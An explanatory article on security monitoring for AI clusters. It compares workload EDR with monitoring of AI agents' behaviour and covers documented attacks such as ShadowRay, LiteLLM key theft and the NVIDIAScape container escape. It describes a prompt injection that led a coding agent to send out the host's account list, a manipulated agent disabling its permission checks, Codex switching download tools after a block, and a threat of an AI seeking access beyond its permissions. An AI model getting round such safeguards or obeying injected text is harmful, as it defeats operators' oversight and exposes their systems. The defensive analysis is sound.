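# Endpoint detection and response for AI training and inference clusters

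## What is endpoint detection and response, and what is there to watch in an AI cluster?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on computers, flags signs of intrusion and lets responders isolate a machine or stop a program on it. An endpoint is any computer attached to a network, from a phone to a server. The most important endpoints for AI developers are servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do a model's arithmetic. Operators join these servers, which engineers call hosts or nodes, into clusters. A training cluster produces a model, and an inference cluster runs it to answer requests. Both hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

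Capable attackers therefore have a reason to break in. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says these attackers include states and skilled insiders, and that the threats include theft of weights and sabotage of training runs. Its main finding is that commonly used security standards were not written for AI training. Operators either treat a training cluster like any other data centre or improvise.

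In an AI cluster, EDR covers workloads. A workload is a unit of computing work, such as a training job or a model server, together with its processes, files, network connections and GPU use. Judging the reasoning or choices of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) is a separate kind of monitoring.

### Recording, detecting, investigating, responding

Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, chose the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" in July 2013 for a group of new tools from companies such as Mandiant, Carbon Black and CrowdStrike. "Endpoint" distinguished the tools from network security products, "threat" covered more than malware, and "detection" and "response" described the two ways customers used the tools. He acknowledged that "endpoint" might suggest workstations and leave out servers, but kept it because he wanted a short name. By 2015 the name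 had become EDR. The official US definition of endpoints, in *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), explicitly includes servers. This White House budget office memorandum sets out how civilian agencies should carry out a presidential order to adopt EDR.

For what a product must actually do, the most exact text is the National Information Assurance Partnership's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a set of requirements against which laboratories test products for US government buyers. It splits the system in two. A sensor on each host sends data to a central server, which stores the data, raises alerts and sends commands back. (The requirements, like most vendors, use "agent" for the sensor, an unlucky word in a field that now has AI agents.)

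An intruder might log in to a training host with a stolen password and run tar, the standard Linux archiving program, on a directory of saved model copies. The sensor must record at least the host's operating system and address, logins, each process as it starts, the libraries that processes load, and the names of new files on disk, so the server receives records of the login, the start of tar and the new archive. Detection software on the server compares these records with rules or with a baseline of normal or declared activity, and raises an alert with a severity and a timeline. An analyst investigates by searching the stored records, perhaps for other hosts where the same account logged in that night. The product must let the analyst respond by ending a process and by quarantining either the host or the malicious file; fetching files from the host for study is an optional feature. What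 the analyst learns becomes a new rule that the detection software applies to later records.

That minimum list doesn't include network connections or anything about GPUs. Vendors can add both, and commercial products commonly record connections. But a product can meet the minimum without either, so a certificate alone is weak evidence that the product suits a GPU cluster.

### Antivirus, log analysis and performance monitoring

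Antivirus software would probably have raised no alarm over the stolen archive, because tar is a legitimate program. Antivirus examines a file just before it runs and allows or blocks it. Elastic's *A taxonomy of endpoint security detection bypasses*, a security vendor's blog post about Windows products, explains that a patient attacker can get past this check by generating variants of a malicious file on a test machine until one passes every scanner, then using that variant. EDR sends a fingerprint of each file to the server whether or not anything looks wrong. If analysts learn months later that a file was malicious, they can search the history for every host that had it.

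The drawback is that detection comes late. According to the same post, hindsight does little against ransomware, whose operators finish within hours or days. Similarly, discovering in March that a copy of the model weights was taken in January explains the loss but doesn't undo it.

A security information and event management platform (SIEM) gathers logs from many sources, such as firewalls, applications and the EDR system itself, and looks for patterns across them. It depends on what those sources send. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts) and so has a blind spot at the other two. A SIEM is useful for a cluster because it can join records that usually sit in different systems, such as a host's process events and the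 scheduler's record of who submitted the job. Joining them is tedious because logs use different time zones and different names for the same field, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress" for an address.

Performance monitoring collects data from the same machines for a different purpose. NVIDIA (2026) describes how its Fleet Intelligence service streams power, temperature, utilisation and hardware errors from GPU hosts so that operators can find chips that are overheating, failing or idle. These readings do not show which account started which program. Performance and security monitoring overlap a little, though. NVIDIA's service also verifies the integrity of firmware, which is a security check, and a GPU that runs hot when the scheduler has given it no work should interest both operators and security teams.

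### Security observability

A rule catches only what its author anticipated. To deal with the rest, security engineers have borrowed the term "observability" from control theory. Rudolf Kálmán coined it in 1960, according to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, to describe how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. Software engineers now use it for the ability to explain any state a system gets into, including states nobody predicted. Charity Majors, in Honeycomb's *Observability*, defines it as being able to ask new questions without shipping new code or gathering new data. Both texts come from people who sell observability tools, but their advice to keep raw events is still sound, because a team that keeps only hourly totals loses the detail it needs to answer questions it thinks of later.

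Salazar and Ivanko (2022) apply the idea to intrusions in *Security Observability with eBPF*, a report made with the security company Isovalent. They want four kinds of event from every container (a packaged program with its own private view of the system): process execution, network connections, file access, and the names of the outside services a program contacts. Their tool, Tetragon, collects these through eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. In one example, a script inside a container reads a file of stored secrets and then connects to an outside domain. Tetragon records an event when the script starts, when a program reads the file, and when the connection opens and closes, with the number of bytes sent. Each event includes a process identifier and the container's name, so an analyst can match related events afterwards.

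An investigator in an AI company might ask which processes, on any host in the past month, read a saved copy of the model and then opened a connection to an address outside the cluster. The investigator can answer this without a rule written in advance, but only if the events were recorded with their file path, process, job and destination. Salazar and Ivanko point out that an investigation can use only what someone chose to collect beforehand.

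People disagree about how much log data to keep. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against sending every log to a SIEM, because the volume makes good detection rules harder to write and produces so many false alarms that analysts stop paying attention. It recommends keeping logs of little security value in cheaper bulk storage. That seems tolerable for observability, provided analysts can still search those logs and the operator keeps them for longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed.

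### A training job, from submission to checkpoint

The running example is a developer with a training cluster of 1,000 hosts, each with 8 GPUs, for a total of 8,000 GPUs. A separate group of 100 inference hosts serves a finished model with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A researcher logs in and submits a job to the scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, which decides which jobs get which hosts. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the services that schedule jobs, grant identities and permissions, and configure the cluster. Submitting a job this way leaves a login record and a scheduler entry with the account, the launch command and the number of hosts. On Kubernetes, the audit log of the central API server, through which every request to the cluster passes, provides much the same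 information. These records are valuable because they show which account asked for which job on which hosts, and an analyst can compare everything the sensors collect later with that request.

The scheduler then starts the job's containers on all 1,000 hosts. Containers share the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host can record each process inside them as it starts, including its program name, arguments, parent process and privileges. Training software typically runs one main process per GPU, so about 8,000 nearly identical processes start within a short time, along with helper processes.

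The helpers load data by reading pieces of the training set from shared storage and handing them over in batches. This activity appears in the host's file events, the storage system's access logs, and the network's flow records, which show how many bytes each pair of machines exchanged.

After that the work moves to the GPUs. In each training step, a GPU runs a batch through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to find how each weight should change. The host's processor does little more than queue instructions, so process events become less frequent during the most compute-intensive part of the job. The remaining sources to watch are GPU telemetry (utilisation, memory, power, temperature, hardware errors) and the job's log, which records the error measure, or loss, and the time each step took.

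The GPUs must also exchange results, because each works on a different share of the data or a different part of the model. Between hosts, this traffic generally uses remote direct memory access, in which network cards bypass the kernel and move data directly from one machine's memory to another's. A sensor that records ordinary network connections misses these transfers, which carry most of the bytes in a training cluster. Network cards and switches count the volume of traffic but don't record its contents. If each GPU has its own port of 400 gigabits per second, the 8,000 ports can together carry 3.2 petabits per second. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this among the main gaps it identifies. It says that monitoring that works for office networks may be infeasible at such throughput, and that the fabric linking the GPUs has no points at which to inspect traffic.

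The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state from which a run can resume after a crash. Checkpoints are larger than finished models. A common recipe saves 12 bytes or more per parameter, so a trillion-parameter run would write at least 12 terabytes each time. Each burst of writing shows up in file events, storage logs and network counters, on a schedule that the job's owner can state in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation's report notes that a checkpoint is both the means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Writing checkpoints is routine, but the only routine reads are by a restart or by a job that tests or deploys the model, so any other read is worth investigating.

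### An inference request, from arrival to answer

Cisco (2026) gives an unusually detailed case study of the serving side, based on a lab system with ten hosts and 16 GPUs serving five models. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant documents before the model answers. An inspection service first checks the incoming prompt for attempts to manipulate the model. A retrieval stage then searches a database for useful passages and ranks them. The model writes an answer, and the inspection service checks it before it is sent out. Many chat services leave out the retrieval but otherwise handle requests in much the same way.

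Inside the model server, the request waits briefly and joins a batch with other people's requests. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The GPUs process the whole prompt, then produce the answer one token at a time, and the server streams the tokens back. Hardly any of this starts a new process or reads from or writes to a disk. The server loads the model's weights from storage when it starts, and they normally stay in GPU memory until it stops.

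The gateway at the front logs the account, time and size of each exchange. The inspection service in Cisco's design returns a verdict on each prompt and answer, which is closer to judging the model's behaviour than its workload. The model server publishes metrics, typically request counts and delays, and each GPU reports its state. Lower in the stack, sensors record process events and every network flow, and the Kubernetes audit log records administrative changes. The hosts report power and temperature, and the switches stream their counters.

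One of Cisco's two clusters, with five hosts, sent 130,000 to 160,000 process and network events a day to the central analysis system. Scaled by host count alone, the 1,100 hosts in the example would send about 29 to 35 million a day, or 330 to 410 a second. This estimate is crude because filter settings can change the count enormously and training hosts behave differently from Cisco's. Still, it suggests that the volume of process records is manageable, whereas the volume of network traffic is too large to store.

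Cisco's lab build provides evidence only about inference. The engineers did not use the GPU-to-GPU network. They had installed the perimeter firewall but not configured it, and they had not independently captured outgoing traffic to prove that prompts and answers stayed on site.

### Two kinds of normal

The same telemetry sources exist in both clusters, but ordinary activity looks different in each.

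| Source | Training cluster | Inference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Staff submit large runs and many small experiments | A deployment system starts servers; people seldom log in |
| Processes | Near-identical processes for weeks, but new scripts and libraries with each experiment | One server program, unchanged between releases |
| Files and storage | Steady reads of training data, large periodic checkpoint writes | Weights read at start-up, then very little |
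| Network | Enormous internal exchange, little need for outside traffic | Small requests and answers, to and from the outside, all day |
| GPUs | High load, in step across hosts | Load follows demand from users |
| Application log | Loss and time per step | Requests, delays, errors |

In a training run across 1,000 hosts, an analyst can compare any host with 999 others that should be doing the same thing at the same moment, so an odd one out is easy to find. Research code makes detection harder because it changes from day to day and pulls in unfamiliar packages. A rule that flagged every new program would flag researchers constantly, and an intruder with a researcher's account can easily blend in. Because the hosts work in step, a single host that a sensor slows down or a responder isolates by mistake can hold up the whole run.

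A model server repeats a narrow task, so its operator can list nearly everything it should do: load the weights, listen on a port, and answer requests. Salazar and Ivanko give the example of a web application that starts a command shell, which is suspicious because web applications rarely need one. The same test works well for a model server. But anyone with an account can send text, and often images or files, to a program that may have an exploitable bug. The server also sends data to outside addresses all day by design, so an outbound connection that would be suspicious from a training host is normal here.

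Both clusters depend on the control plane. The Foundation for American Innovation's report calls it a multiplier of damage because a compromise there can cascade across every host. The control plane can also give misleading evidence. In a demonstration attack, Salazar and Ivanko used a container with excessive privileges to place a file in the directory from which a host starts its own containers. A bug in Kubernetes then kept the new container out of the API server's listings. An analyst who relied on the control plane would have seen nothing wrong, but process events from the host showed the intruder's program running.

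## How does monitoring a workload differ from monitoring an AI agent's behaviour?

An AI agent works in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a task, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or query a database. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The session transcript contains the task, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. To monitor the agent's behaviour, people or another model read this transcript and judge whether the agent is acting as it should.

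Workload monitoring relies on the process, file, network and GPU records that a cluster's sensors collect. Analysts use these records to judge whether a process or connection belongs on that host, whereas they read an agent's transcript to judge whether an action fits the agent's task and permissions.

| | Workload monitoring | Agent-behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Processes, files, connections and GPU use | An AI agent's messages, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning |
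| Evidence | Kernel events, network flow records, file fingerprints, scheduler logs | Prompts, tool arguments and results, the agent's list of permissions |
| What counts as normal | The declared job, or the past behaviour of similar containers | Whatever the current task needs and the operator allows |
| Question | Does this process or connection belong here? | Does this action fit the task and its permissions? |
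| What responders can stop | A process, a connection or a whole host | A tool call, a session, or the agent's access to a tool |

The biggest practical difference is what counts as normal. NVIDIA says that containers started from the same image should behave alike, so its Argus software builds a profile of each kind of container and flags departures from it. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), of the security company Sysdig, explain in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* why this approach suits a model server well but a coding agent badly. They argue that a conventional program's code limits what it can do, whereas an agent's behaviour changes with each prompt. An agent can read any file and start any program that its user can. In this respect, they say, agents resemble human users more than programs.

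### Four cases

**A human intruder copies the weights.** In the theft described earlier, an intruder with a stolen password archives saved copies of the model. No AI agent takes part, so there is no transcript for agent-behaviour monitoring to check, and it misses the theft. Workload monitoring can record each step, and some products also aim to block the copying. NVIDIA describes a system called DOCA Vault that checks every request to open, read or write a file against a policy that sets what each process may do to which files.

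Suppose a user asks an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records from March, and it removes every record from March. Sensors on the host record an approved program sending an encrypted request to an approved database, just as they would for a correct deletion. The database's log may record the account and the deleted records, but it doesn't show that the user wanted something else. Someone reading the agent's transcript can compare the instruction with the deletion.

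*AIDR*, a white paper from the EDR vendor CrowdStrike, describes a similar mistake at an unnamed company. The company told its agent to share project files with colleagues, and the agent put them on a public file-sharing service, exposing them to everyone. Nobody had compromised the agent. This mistake is slightly easier to detect than the deleted records, because a network sensor could have flagged the connection to an unfamiliar service.

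An attacker can send a malicious request that exploits a bug in the software serving a model and makes the model server start a command shell. The model itself takes no action, but a process event shows a shell with the model server as its parent. NVIDIA's Argus service is supposed to detect this. *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), an NVIDIA deployment guide, covers the reverse shell, which connects outwards to an attacker who then types commands into it. Argus reports the process, the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes transferred. A service that inspects prompts may have a copy of the request, but the harmful part could be a malformed image with no suspicious wording, and neither the prompt nor the model's answer would show that a shell had started.

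Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent why a training job loads data slowly, and the agent writes a program that scans the internal network by trying to connect to every address in the cluster. The host's sensors record a new process opening hundreds of connections within seconds. The agent's transcript contains the tool call that ran the program and, if the agent wrote the program during the session, its text.

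The scan shows up in both monitors because the agent acts by writing text that then runs as a program. The connection records show which machines the program reached and whether it is still running. The transcript shows whether anyone asked for a scan, which would be appropriate for an agent doing security testing, or whether the idea came from a web page the agent had read.

If an agent launches a scanning program, responders would probably need to both end the agent's session and kill the program. Ending the session may leave the program running in the background, and killing only the program leaves the agent free to try again by another route.

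### How much can system events reveal about intent?

Workload monitoring records system events, which usually reveal little about whether an agent has been hijacked. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that writes a data analysis script and a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one. In both cases the system events show a program writing a file. Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document, web page or error message that the agent will read. The injection happens while the model processes text, so only its consequences produce system events.

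The best field evidence on this problem comes from *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, which examined the detection rules that coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines during one week in June 2026. Among rules that block activity, rules against credential theft made up 56% of the hits, counted by machine, and rules against running suspicious programs made up 29%.

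Much of this was apparently harmless. The most common credential alert fires when a program decrypts login data saved in a browser, and a popular add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does so to operate the browser for its user. In another example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site using certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. After Sophos' software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to bitsadmin, another tool that intruders often misuse. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

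Sometimes the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent's actions were malicious. The coding tool Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at login, a common way for intruders to keep access to a machine. The rule blocked it, but without the script's contents Sophos could not confirm its purpose. Elastic describes a similar case on a Mac, where shells started under Claude Code collected an application's metrics, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program to keep running. Either a developer sharing unfinished work or an intruder setting up lasting access could have done this. The Hacker News (2026), a trade publication, lists three possible sources of such actions: harmless agents, agents that attackers run, and agents that attackers have hijacked.

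Sophos' figures show which rules agents set off but not how many agent sessions set off none, so they don't give a false alarm rate. They also come from ordinary Windows computers rather than AI clusters. An inference host that runs one model server and no agents would hardly have a problem with false alarms from agents. The problem could be serious on a training cluster where researchers let coding agents write and launch experiments, because the research code there already varies from day to day.

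Security teams can detect some risky activity without knowing the intent behind it. Hernández and Lo Prete don't try to infer intent. Their rules flag four events: the installation of a coding agent, an agent reading sensitive files, another program reading an agent's stored credentials, and the launch of an agent with its safety controls switched off. They also say that many older rules, such as those for reverse shells, work unchanged on activity that an agent starts. Sophos agrees that some rules should still trigger on agents, since dumping stored passwords is risky whoever does it.

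A rule against an action that is nearly always dangerous works without information about the agent's motive. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call system events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise". But such a rule doesn't help with the deleted customer records, because deleting records was part of the agent's job.

### What does a transcript leave out?

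A transcript covers only what the software around the agent records. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this gap by comparing two records of the same session. One came from Langfuse, a widely used tool that logs an agent's model calls and tool use, and the other from the paper's own sensor, which uses eBPF to follow processes and files in the kernel.

In the test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A monitoring script that was already running on the host, unconnected to the agent, later started a program that read the renamed file. Langfuse recorded the agent's actions but not the monitoring script's. The kernel sensor linked all of these events by marking the agent's processes, then passing the mark to any file they wrote and any process that read the file. In another case, a background program tried to read a marked file tens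 of seconds after the agent had finished, and the sensor still linked the attempt to the agent.

The sensor reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. But the researchers designed the scenario to cross the boundary of the agent's session, so the result shows that the gap exists, not how often it matters. They also acknowledge that Langfuse can follow work across programs if developers set up each one to pass the trace along. An attacker's program is very unlikely to do this, and so are most ordinary system tools.

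Even without such detours, the visible record can show very little of what an agent did. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a coding session in which the developer received a single response. In ten seconds, the agent went through its loop five times and the kernel recorded 64 program launches. A complete transcript would presumably list the five commands but would still omit most of the launches.

An agent's built-in permission checks run inside its own process, with its user's privileges, and Hernández and Lo Prete warn that a manipulated agent may disable them. Such an agent could also alter any log it has permission to edit. Missing detail is a problem even without tampering. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that current traces are poor at establishing which input caused an action.

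Replacing transcripts with kernel records would fill one gap in monitoring but create another. Cui and colleagues state that their sensor records neither the prompt nor the model's replies. It can show that the agent's data reached another program, but not whether the user wanted it to.

### Putting the two records together

AgentSight is an attempt to join them. Zheng and colleagues use eBPF to copy the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library has them in readable form, and to record system events at the same time. Their software then links a system event to a model reply using three clues:

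- the process descends from the agent's process;
- the event follows the reply closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- the event contains a file name, address or command that also appears in the reply.

A second model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions make sense for the task.

The researchers tested this on a coding agent told to download and build a C program. The agent followed the program's documentation to a web page containing a hidden prompt, which led it to read the host's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. The harmful command looked like a step in the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

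That is one staged attack on one server. Zheng and colleagues give no count of false alarms on harmless sessions, which an operator would most want after reading Sophos' examples. To keep the volume down, AgentSight passes on events only from the agent and the processes it starts, so it would probably filter out events from the unconnected script in Cui and colleagues' test.

### "AI detection and response"

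Security vendors sell agent-behaviour monitoring as a product category called AI detection and response (AIDR). Zenity, which sells such a product, says the name deliberately parallels EDR. Vendors justify the separate category mostly by arguing that existing tools can't interpret content. CrowdStrike says that EDR can't determine whether a prompt contains malicious instructions, and that older tools record traffic between an application and a model without interpreting its meaning. CyberDefenders' *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, a glossary entry, makes the same point about network sensors, which see both an injected prompt and an honest question as encrypted web requests of the same form.

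The argument is right within its limits, but vendors define the category differently. Wiz limits it to protecting prompts, agents, models and data pipelines. Expel's *What is AI detection and response (AIDR)?* includes attacks in which AI is only the attacker's tool, so an AI-assisted break-in at a company with no AI systems would qualify. CrowdStrike has the widest definition, with seven layers that include infrastructure and identities. On a GPU cluster, that definition covers much of what EDR already does.

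CrowdStrike's white paper also describes the gap in existing tools as structural, something their makers won't fix in the next release. Yet it says the company's existing EDR sensor already collects the process records needed to secure AI agents, with no new sensor to deploy. These claims are awkward together, but both can be true if the process records were always adequate and the missing parts were the prompts and the link between prompts and processes. That makes CrowdStrike's version of AIDR largely an addition to EDR. CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon Guardian in September, promising to trace a user's prompt through each tool call to the system actions that followed.

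### Why "AI factory" products combine them

"AI factory" is NVIDIA's term for a data centre built to train and run models and, increasingly, to run AI agents. When agents share the facility with training jobs and model servers, one operator must handle all four cases above, which gives vendors a reason to sell products for all of them together.

The clearest example is Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in October. It runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system, placed on the only path between an agent's host and the model. One component, DOCA Tower, decrypts the agent's requests and checks them against the operator's rules. Argus reads the host's memory to identify what is running in the agent's container. A rule can use both, for example to refuse a request from a container whose fingerprint isn't on the approved list. NVIDIA says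 specialised models can also examine the agent's messages for signs that its behaviour is drifting.

NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a report by the German trade publication Hardwareluxx, cautions that it is unclear whether the system can reliably detect all unwanted agent activity, and that much depends on how operators write the rules. Fast containment is of little use if the rules permit the unwanted action.

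Other offerings bundle separate components. CrowdStrike (2026) and Dell announced one in November 2026 for Dell's AI factory line. Falcon Guardian covers agents, Falcon Cloud Security covers containers and Kubernetes, and a SIEM combines their records. Guardian already worked with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a restricted environment, but the connection to Sentry was still planned. In a separate announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) said the sensor that would record process, file and network activity inside OpenShell was also planned.

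Buyers should also check which operating systems a product supports. At launch, CrowdStrike listed Windows and macOS as the systems where Guardian could discover agents, but GPU clusters nearly always run Linux. A developer whose 1,000 training hosts run no agents would get little from Guardian anyway and would need the workload component. If researchers' agents can submit jobs to those hosts, the developer needs both components. It could reasonably ask the vendor to stage all four cases on a Linux GPU host and show which component raises each alarm.

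## Which attacks on training and inference clusters is it meant to catch?

A threat model describes an attack in advance by specifying the asset worth protecting, the attacker who wants it, the access that attacker starts with and the harm sought. Operators of AI clusters have little shared vocabulary for events such as tampering with checkpoints or sabotaging a training run, a gap that the Foundation for American Innovation has identified.

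What monitoring can detect depends most on the attacker's starting access. An outsider has to break in, which usually means doing something no legitimate user does. An employee with an approved account skips that step, so sensors can record only the harmful act, which may look like ordinary work.

RAND, a US research organisation, has compiled a broad list of ways to attack AI systems. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints it in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, leaked electromagnetic signals and armed break-ins. Software on a server can't record a bribe or a tapped cable. All seven threats in the table can leave traces in a cluster's telemetry, though each has a version that leaves none.

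| Threat | Asset | Attacker | Access at the start | Harm sought | Heavier on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A finished model or checkpoint | State, competitor, insider | A stolen or genuine staff account | A usable copy of the model | Both |
| Theft of computing time | Processors, GPUs, access to a model | Criminals | An exposed service or leaked key | Free computing at the operator's cost | Both |
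| Malicious package or model file | The job that loads it, with its credentials | Criminals, states | None, until a researcher downloads the file | Stolen keys, lasting access | Training |
| Exploited model server | The server and the network behind it | Anyone able to send a request | A public address | Stolen data, a way further in | Inference |
| Container escape | The host and other work on it | A malicious customer or an intruder | Permission to run a container | Control of the host | Shared clusters |
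| Insider sabotage | A training run | An employee, perhaps under pressure | An approved account | A faulty or lost model | Training |
| AI system acting against its operator | The cluster and systems beyond it | The model | Permission to run code in a sandbox | Access or resources it shouldn't have | Wherever agents run |

### Theft of computing time

In the best-documented attacks on AI clusters, criminals used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. They got in through Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs, including training jobs and model servers, across many machines. Anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard, normally on port 8265, could run any shell command as a job without logging in. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this a feature, because its documentation tells users to keep Ray inside a protected network. Many users exposed it to the internet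 anyway, and according to Oligo Security, official deployment guides encouraged this by having the dashboard listen on every network interface.

Oligo, which sells software for monitoring running programs, reported the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Its researchers examined exposed dashboards whose job histories listed the commands intruders had submitted. The oldest reverse shell they found dated from 5 September 2023. Other jobs had installed cryptocurrency miners or printed the file of hashed passwords.

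Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Its estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is much less reliable, because it covers machines that might have been compromised and Oligo showed no calculation, only a top cloud price of $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives the same dates but appears to repeat Oligo's account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

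Two of the company's researchers, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign by different attackers. They had gone back to Ray after noticing it in customers' systems, and in early November 2025 they found exposed clusters fetching scripts from an attacker's account on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray dashboards. It made each vulnerable machine contact an address they were watching, so victims identified themselves.
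2. Another job listed the cluster's live hosts and used Ray's own scheduler to run a script on every one.
3. The attackers' code counted the processors and GPUs, then claimed 60% of them for mining.
4. A scheduled task downloaded the latest script every 15 minutes, which reinfected any host that someone had cleaned.

This attack is easy to notice on a host with a sensor, because Ray starts a shell, the shell starts a download, and a new program opens a long-lived connection to a mining pool. The attackers renamed some processes to look like kernel workers, which are Linux's internal helper tasks. A real kernel worker has no program file on disk, so a sensor that records each program's path and parent can distinguish the two. The network traffic was harder to recognise because the miners used encrypted connections on port 443, as ordinary websites do.

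The attackers had more success hiding from Ray's dashboard. On one cluster, it showed 0% GPU utilisation while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use, which Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute to a hidden miner. The reading alone doesn't prove this, since an idle model server also holds GPU memory.

The 60% limit also makes averages misleading. In a compromised cluster of more than a thousand machines, 60% of the cluster ran at full processor load, so an overall average would make the cluster look moderately busy. Boira Cuevas, of Sysdig, concludes from this campaign that no single metric is enough. That is sound advice, although he says the attackers kept GPU usage low, whereas Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers hid it.

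Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz do not give a total for compromised servers. It is unclear from either account whether any victim ran EDR. Closing one port to the internet would have stopped either campaign at its first step.

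A thief can also steal computing time by using the model without tampering with the machine. Techzine reports that honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign in which attackers found exposed model servers and sold access to them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* compares this theft to cryptocurrency mining, and adds that some attackers used hijacked servers to run hacking agents against other organisations.

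On the host, the theft looks like a model server answering requests, so the best place to find it is the gateway's log of each account's use. Even that log would look normal if the thief used a customer's key and kept to the customer's usual volume.

The nearest equivalent on a training cluster is a researcher who runs a private job under a team's name. The scheduler lists the job as approved, so detecting it depends on comparing what the GPUs do with what the researcher declared.

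### Exploited model servers

Attackers can often exploit a model server just by sending it a request, so this threat mainly affects inference clusters. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports what attackers did to honeypots running common AI software. That software included LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them.

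LiteLLM lets a user test a connection to an outside tool by supplying the command that starts the tool. Attackers supplied a script that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, launched it and deleted the folder it came from. The script then sent back a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. The miner kept running with almost nothing left on disk, so a later file scan would probably have missed it. A process event recorded at launch would survive the deletion if the sensor had already sent it to the central server.

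In other sessions, attackers ran a short Python command to print the gateway's master key. Because the key wasn't in any file, a rule against reading credential files would miss this, but a process event that included the command's arguments would show it. Wiz recommends watching for AI servers that start a shell, however the attacker got in.

Some attacks on model servers never start a shell. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes one against LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving models, including ones that read images. When a request linked to an image, vulnerable versions fetched whatever address the link gave, even one on the operator's private network. Sysdig set up a honeypot soon after a public advisory described the flaw, and the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page.

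The attacker sent ten distinct requests in eight minutes. One was to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can get its own credentials. Others checked for databases and an administrative page on the same machine. The useful evidence was that the model server connected to addresses it had no reason to contact. Sysdig says its standard rule for the metadata service would have raised an alarm on the first request. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is plausible because the rule is simple.

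Sysdig's broader advice is less convincing. It says that inference processes should make no connections to private addresses or to other services on the same host in normal operation, but it also says that inference systems typically come with a cache and a database. A server that contacts them would routinely break the rule, so an operator would need a list of the internal addresses each server legitimately uses.

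The hardest version to detect stays inside the server's process. An attacker who got code running there could read other users' requests from memory and send them out as the text of an ordinary answer, without needing a new program, file or connection.

### Escape from a container

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use, gives containers access to GPUs. Whenever a container starts, the toolkit runs setup programs called hooks on the host as root, with full administrative privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how one hook gave an attacker control of the host.

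The hook inherited environment variables (named settings passed to a program) from the container's image, so an attacker who built the image could set LD_PRELOAD, which makes a Linux program load an extra library when it starts. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working directory, so the image could supply the malicious library too. An attacker could therefore use a three-line build file to create an image that made the toolkit load their code into a root process on the host.

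Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 had the flaw, although the oldest had it in only one operating mode. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. The year before, Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit that also allowed full takeover of the host.

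A sensor on the host could catch this escape by recording that the toolkit's setup program loaded a library from inside a container. A product that meets the US government's minimum requirements should record that event, but it may not have a rule that flags it. A sensor inside the container would record nothing useful, because the setup program runs outside it. The host sensor has little time to report the event, since an attacker with root can try to switch the sensor off. An escape through a kernel bug might not produce a library event.

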